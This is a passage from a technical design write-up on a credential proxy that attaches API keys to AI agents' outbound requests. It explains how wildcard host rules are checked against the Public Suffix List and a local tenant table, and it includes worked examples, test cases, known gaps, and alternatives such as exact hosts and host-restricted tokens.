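The proxy must use the same hostname to check the host rules, connect to the server, verify the certificate and fill in the Host header. Otherwise an agent could pass the host rule check with one name and reach another tenant with a different one. A redirect leads to a new request, so the proxy checks the host rules again.

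Amazon's domain shows why the proxy can't rely on the load check alone. The list doesn't contain amazonaws.com, so its public suffix is com and `*.amazonaws.com` passes. But Amazon also gives customers names under subdomains such as s3.amazonaws.com. In the Go discussion, a developer points out that if s3.amazonaws.com is on the list, the registrable domain of sub.s3.amazonaws.com can't be amazonaws.com. If the proxy didn't also compare zones, it would send a key to that host under the rule `**.amazonaws.com`.

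The comparison is still needed when a wildcard can match only one label. A user of Go's *x/net/publicsuffix* reported that the library could not derive a registrable domain for ec2-34-205-106-31.compute-1.amazonaws.com. Names of this form belong to virtual machines that Amazon's customers rent. The list had a wildcard that made each of these names a public suffix, but it didn't cover compute-1.amazonaws.com itself. A host rule for *.compute-1.amazonaws.com therefore passes the load check and matches any customer's machine, even when the rule's wildcard is limited to one label. The request check rejects the request because the machine's name has no zone.

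When the load check finds listed suffixes beneath a rule's base, it is better to warn the operator which suffixes the rule will leave out than to refuse the base. Refusing every such base would be stricter and simpler, but it would block *.amazonaws.com for operators who only call Amazon's own services.

Amazon's entries change, so nobody should copy them from an example. According to the Go discussion, an earlier version of the list had *.s3.amazonaws.com where a later one had s3.amazonaws.com. The procedure gives the same answer for sub.s3.amazonaws.com under either version, but its answers for other hosts may differ.

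### A similar comparison in Chromium

Chromium already compares registrable domains when a server sets a cookie with a Domain attribute. Debian's *cookie_util.cc*, from its package of Chromium 139, shows these steps:

1. Chromium finds the registrable domain of the requesting host, using both sections of the list.
2. If there is none, because the host is an IP address, a one-label intranet name or a public suffix, Chromium accepts only a Domain value identical to the host and makes the cookie host-only.
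3. Otherwise it finds the registrable domain of the Domain value and refuses the cookie if the two differ.
4. It then checks that the host equals the Domain value or lies beneath it.

An older copy in Chromium's repository contains the same steps. These steps prevent alice.apps.example.com from setting a cookie for example.com when apps.example.com is on the list, which the written standard would allow. Servo, a browser engine written in Rust, also compares registrable domains to determine whether two addresses belong to the same site.

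The credential procedure differs from Chromium's mainly in what it compares. Chromium receives a proposed scope from a host, so it can check the scope against that host immediately. When a proxy loads a rule, it has only the operator's base and doesn't know the host until a request arrives.

### Worked examples

The results below use a small, fixed list with the entries `com`, `io`, `example`, `co.uk`, `github.io`, `s3.amazonaws.com` and `*.compute-1.amazonaws.com`. The real list doesn't contain `example`, but some of the made-up hosts need a listed ending. The tenant table and the overrides are empty unless a row mentions them.

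| Rule | Requested host | Load check | Labels and depth | Zone of host / base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| api.example.com | api.example.com | Exact rule | Identical | Not needed | Send |
| *.example.com | api.example.com | Pass | Match | example.com / example.com | Send |
| *.example.com | example.com | Pass | No extra label | Not reached | Refuse |
| *.example.com | badexample.com | Pass | No match | Not reached | Refuse |
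| *.example.com | v2.api.example.com | Pass | Too deep | Not reached | Refuse |
| *.co.uk | example.co.uk | Refuse | Not reached | Not reached | Refuse |
| *.example.co.uk | api.example.co.uk | Pass | Match | example.co.uk / example.co.uk | Send |
| *.github.io | alice.github.io | Refuse | Not reached | Not reached | Refuse |
| `**.amazonaws.com` | sub.s3.amazonaws.com | Pass | Match | sub.s3.amazonaws.com / amazonaws.com | Refuse |
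| *.amazonaws.com | s3.amazonaws.com | Pass | Match | none / amazonaws.com | Refuse |
| *.compute-1.amazonaws.com | ec2-34-205-106-31.compute-1.amazonaws.com | Pass | Match | none / amazonaws.com | Refuse |
| *.service.example | mallory.service.example | Pass | Match | service.example / service.example | Send |
| *.service.example, with service.example in the tenant table | mallory.service.example | Refuse | Not reached | Not reached | Refuse |
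| *.payments.corp | api.payments.corp | Refuse | Not reached | Not reached | Refuse |
| *.payments.corp, with an override for corp | api.payments.corp | Pass | Match | corp / corp | Send |

Two of these results are wrong or at least inconvenient. The proxy sends Acme's key to mallory.service.example because nobody has recorded that service.example has tenants. It also refuses s3.amazonaws.com, Amazon's own host, because it is on the list as a suffix. An exact rule fixes the Amazon case, much as a browser lets github.io keep a host-only cookie. Fixing the Acme case requires either an exact rule or an entry for service.example in the tenant table.

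### A local table of tenant domains

According to the Public Suffix List, owners "may wish" to add a domain if they give its subdomains to "mutually-untrusting parties". Listing is voluntary, so an operator needs somewhere to record shared domains that the list lacks.

The tenant table uses the same format as the public suffix list, so the lookup can treat its entries as additional suffixes. An entry for `service.example` makes the proxy refuse the rule `*.service.example` but still accept `*.acme.service.example`, which covers only hosts under Acme's own name. With an entry for `apps.example.com`, the rule `**.example.com` still works for the owner's API, but the request check refuses `alice.apps.example.com`.

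An operator can decide whether a domain belongs in the table by checking whether a stranger could open an account and get a name under it. Chaser Systems describes cloud tenants as "anybody with a credit card". The operator can often check sign-up rules in a few minutes on the service's sign-up page, but someone has to think of doing so. A vendor could reduce the work by shipping a starting table for common API hosts.

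The table should only add boundaries, so the proxy has to reject two kinds of entry. The first is an exception rule, which would remove a boundary. The second is an entry under an ending that the public suffix list doesn't contain, such as corp. That entry would make corp a known suffix, and *.payments.corp would then pass the load check without an override. Any other entry needs little review, because a mistaken one can only make the proxy refuse a request, which the operator will notice.

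### Overrides for an organisation that owns a suffix

Some refusals are wrong because one organisation controls every name under a suffix. Mozilla gives the example of Amazon, which runs the .amazon top-level domain and is entitled to a certificate for *.amazon. Amazon may also want a host rule for *.amazon. A company whose internal hosts all end in corp has a similar need.

An override widens where a key may go, so it should be specific. Each one names:

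- the suffix
- the secret that may use it
- the organisation that controls the suffix, and how the operator knows
- the person who approved it, and a date for reviewing it

The proxy shouldn't offer a general switch that turns off suffix checks. An operator whose agent failed overnight would be tempted to use it, and that would turn off the checks for every other rule. An override for one suffix leaves deeper boundaries in place. If amazon has an override but apps.amazon is in the tenant table, the zone of bob.apps.amazon is still bob.apps.amazon, so the proxy doesn't send it the key under `**.amazon`.

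An internal domain can include machines that its owner doesn't trust. In WHATWG's *Security thoughts*, a 2010 mailing-list discussion, Perry Smith pointed out that an internal domain can in effect be a public suffix for the people on the network. If a company gives each laptop that joins its wireless network a name under corp, the rule *.corp covers all the laptops. The operator should use a narrower base such as payments.corp, where only the payments team can create names.

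### When the list is missing or old

If the proxy has no list, it rejects wildcard rules and still serves exact ones. This is less disruptive than not starting, and an operator on a closed network can use only exact hosts or copy the list in by hand.

A damaged list is more dangerous than a missing one. With an empty file, the usual algorithm would treat uk as the suffix of co.uk and accept *.co.uk, but this procedure refuses it because it doesn't accept answers from the default rule. If a download stops after the ICANN section, however, com still works normally but github.io is treated as an ordinary domain, so the procedure would accept *.github.io. The proxy should therefore look up a few known names from both sections before it uses a new copy, and keep the previous copy if any answer is wrong.

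Judging by McQuistin and colleagues' figures, an old copy of the public suffix list can be nearly harmless until one large service joins the list, so the evidence doesn't establish an age limit. A reasonable compromise is for the proxy to refuse new wildcard rules once its copy is 90 days old but let existing ones continue, with a warning. If it stopped the existing rules too, a failed download could halt every agent that depends on a wildcard, and the operator would probably remove the check.

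### Updating the list and rechecking rules

The Public Suffix List is available as a file, along with a feed of changes. The file starts with comments that give its version, such as 2025-01-16_09-12-01_UTC, and the commit it came from. The proxy should store the version with each decision so that someone investigating a leak can see which boundaries the proxy used.

After each download, at most once a day, the proxy does the following:

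1. It tests the new copy with the known names.
2. It runs the load check again for every stored wildcard rule.
3. It runs the request check again for every host in its log that has received a secret through a wildcard.
4. It applies new refusals immediately, but holds new permissions until the operator approves them.
5. It reports each changed result, with the old and new versions of the list.

Suppose an operator has a rule for *.newhost.com, and newhost.com joins the public suffix list in June because the company has been renting out subdomains since January. Once the proxy loads the updated list, it refuses the rule, and the agent loses access to the operator's own host until someone adds an exact rule. This is annoying, but keeping the wildcard rule would mean still sending the key to a domain whose owner has just confirmed that strangers share it.

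The report should also show which hosts received the key before June. If they include one the operator doesn't recognise, the operator has to revoke the key.

New permissions need approval because a suffix can disappear from the list for reasons unrelated to the operator. The maintainers may remove an entry that a company no longer needs, or a company may ask for the removal to make its logins work. Without approval, a rule that the proxy had refused would then become active, perhaps after everyone had forgotten about it.

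### Test cases for code review

Tests should use a fixed suffix list because the public suffix list keeps changing. The Apache Software Foundation tests its HTTP client with a short file that contains invented suffixes such as xx and real ones such as appspot.com and *.compute.amazonaws.com.

These cases cover mistakes that other programs have made or that the procedure invites. They use the list from the worked examples with appspot.com, \*.ck and !www.ck added:

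| Input | Expected result | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rule *.co.UK | Refuse at load | Looking up a name before converting it to lower case |
| Rule *.appspot.com | Refuse at load | Leaving out the private section, or treating a suffix as its own registrable domain |
| Rule www.\*.com | Refuse at load | Checking only a leading asterisk |
| Rule *.2.7, host 192.0.2.7 | Refuse | Comparing IP addresses by their endings |
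| Rule *.www.ck, host shop.www.ck | Send | Ignoring exception rules |
| Rule *.example.com, host API.example.com. | Send | Mishandling capitals or a final dot |
| Rule *.example.com, host api.example.com.. | Refuse | Removing every final dot |
| Rule *.bücher.example, host api.xn--bcher-kva.example | Send | Comparing Unicode with Punycode |
| Rule *.compute-1.amazonaws.com, host ec2-34-205-106-31.compute-1.amazonaws.com | Refuse without crashing | Assuming that every host has a registrable domain |
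| Rule *.newhost.com, with newhost.com added to the list after loading | Refuse the next request | Keeping old results after an update |
| Rule *.example.com, no list | Refuse at load | Treating a missing list as permission |
| Rule api.example.com, no list | Send | Applying the list to exact rules |

The EC2 case comes from the report in Go's *x/net/publicsuffix* about a program that stopped with an error when the library returned no registrable domain. A proxy that crashes at this point doesn't leak the key, but an attacker who can choose the agent's destination could crash the proxy at will.

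Each test that expects a refusal should also check the reason for it. If Chromium's certificate test with the misspelled *.exmaple had checked for the reason "public suffix", it would have received "no match" and failed, and its author would have noticed the mistake.

### What the procedure cannot see

The procedure checks only names, so it can't detect that unrelated parties share a domain unless the domain has been listed as shared. A company may run hooks.example.com, where any customer can create a page that records incoming requests. This host has the same registrable domain as api.example.com, and under a rule for *.example.com the proxy sends it the key. Adding example.com to the tenant table would help, because the proxy would then refuse the wildcard and the operator would have to name api.example.com.

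It also can't separate tenants who share one host and differ only by path, such as api.service.example/acme/ and api.service.example/mallory/. Even an exact host rule covers both. The right tool is a path limit, which fnox and some other proxies offer. It works better than a cookie's Path attribute because scripts have no access to the proxy's key. But the proxy and the service must resolve paths the same way. If the proxy allows anything under /acme/ and the service turns /acme/../mallory/ into /mallory/, Mallory can still receive the key.

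Hijacked subdomains are the third gap. When an attacker claims shop.example.com through a forgotten DNS record, the name, its zone and the attacker's new certificate all look correct. Squarcina and colleagues found subdomains open to this attack even at well-known organisations, so an operator who writes a wildcard for a large company's domain is trusting the company to maintain its DNS records as well as trusting its staff.

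A proxy could partly cover the first and third gaps by holding the key when a wildcard first matches a host, until the operator approves that host. Chaser Systems' firewall does something similar for technical reasons. When a program first contacts a name that matches a pattern, the firewall logs the name with the pattern, adds a rule for that exact name and blocks the connection for 10 to 90 seconds while it validates the DNS results. Since most agents probably use the same few hosts repeatedly, approving each host once would require far fewer prompts than approving every request. But an unattended agent would still stop at each new host, and the operator might approve mallory.service.example without looking closely.

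### Exact hosts, separate keys and restricted tokens

Acme can avoid most of these problems by replacing *.service.example with exact rules for acme-eu.service.example and acme-us.service.example. Mallory's host then matches neither rule. However, Acme needs a separate entry for each host, and requests to a new region will fail if Acme forgets to add its rule. Acme also has to delete the entry when it gives up a host, because the service might let another customer take the name.

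Exact rules are harder to maintain when a service generates its host names. Chaser Systems, which has more than 100 million lines of customer firewall logs, says that unpredictable names mostly belong to content delivery networks or to APIs that spread their load over several hosts, and that usually only a small part of the name varies. For example, Datadog's monitoring agent contacts hosts such as 7-32-3-app.agent.datadoghq.com, where 7-32-3 is the agent's version number. A pattern that lets only those digits vary is much narrower than *.datadoghq.com.

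A credential proxy could support such patterns in the first label and apply both suffix checks to the rest. On a shared domain, a pattern is safe only if the service, rather than the tenant, chooses the characters the wildcard matches. Chaser Systems warns about a name under googleusercontent.com that starts with 890831537354, apparently a customer's project number. A wildcard in place of that number would match every customer's project.

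Acme can also use a different key for each host. The proxy could still send a key to the wrong place, but a leaked key for acme-eu would give access only to that database. This helps only if the service can limit each key to one database, and it means there are more keys to issue, replace and revoke.

If the service supports it, a token can be restricted to one host. The proxy obtains a token for the destination host before each request, and every other host on the service rejects it. If the agent sends a request to Mallory's host, she receives a token for mallory.service.example, which she can't use at acme-eu.service.example. A signature that covers the host name has the same effect. The restriction has to name the tenant's host, because if the token were valid for all of service.example, Mallory could reuse it against Acme.

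| Arrangement | If the agent calls Mallory's host | If a stranger takes over acme-eu after Acme gives it up | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildcard with both checks, one key | She gets the key, unless the list or tenant table contains service.example | The stranger gets a key that also opens acme-us | Keeping the list and table current |
| Exact hosts, one key | She gets nothing | The stranger gets a key that also opens acme-us, if Acme left the rule in place | One entry for each host |
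| Exact hosts, one key each | She gets nothing | The stranger gets only the old acme-eu key | More keys to issue and revoke |
| Wildcard, tokens restricted to one host | She gets a token for her own host | The stranger gets a token for acme-eu | Support in both the service and the proxy |

Of the arrangements in the table, only restricted tokens make a wildcard safe when nobody knows who shares the domain. But an operator can't add them to an API that accepts only a fixed key. Exact rules work with every proxy compared earlier and need no support from the service.
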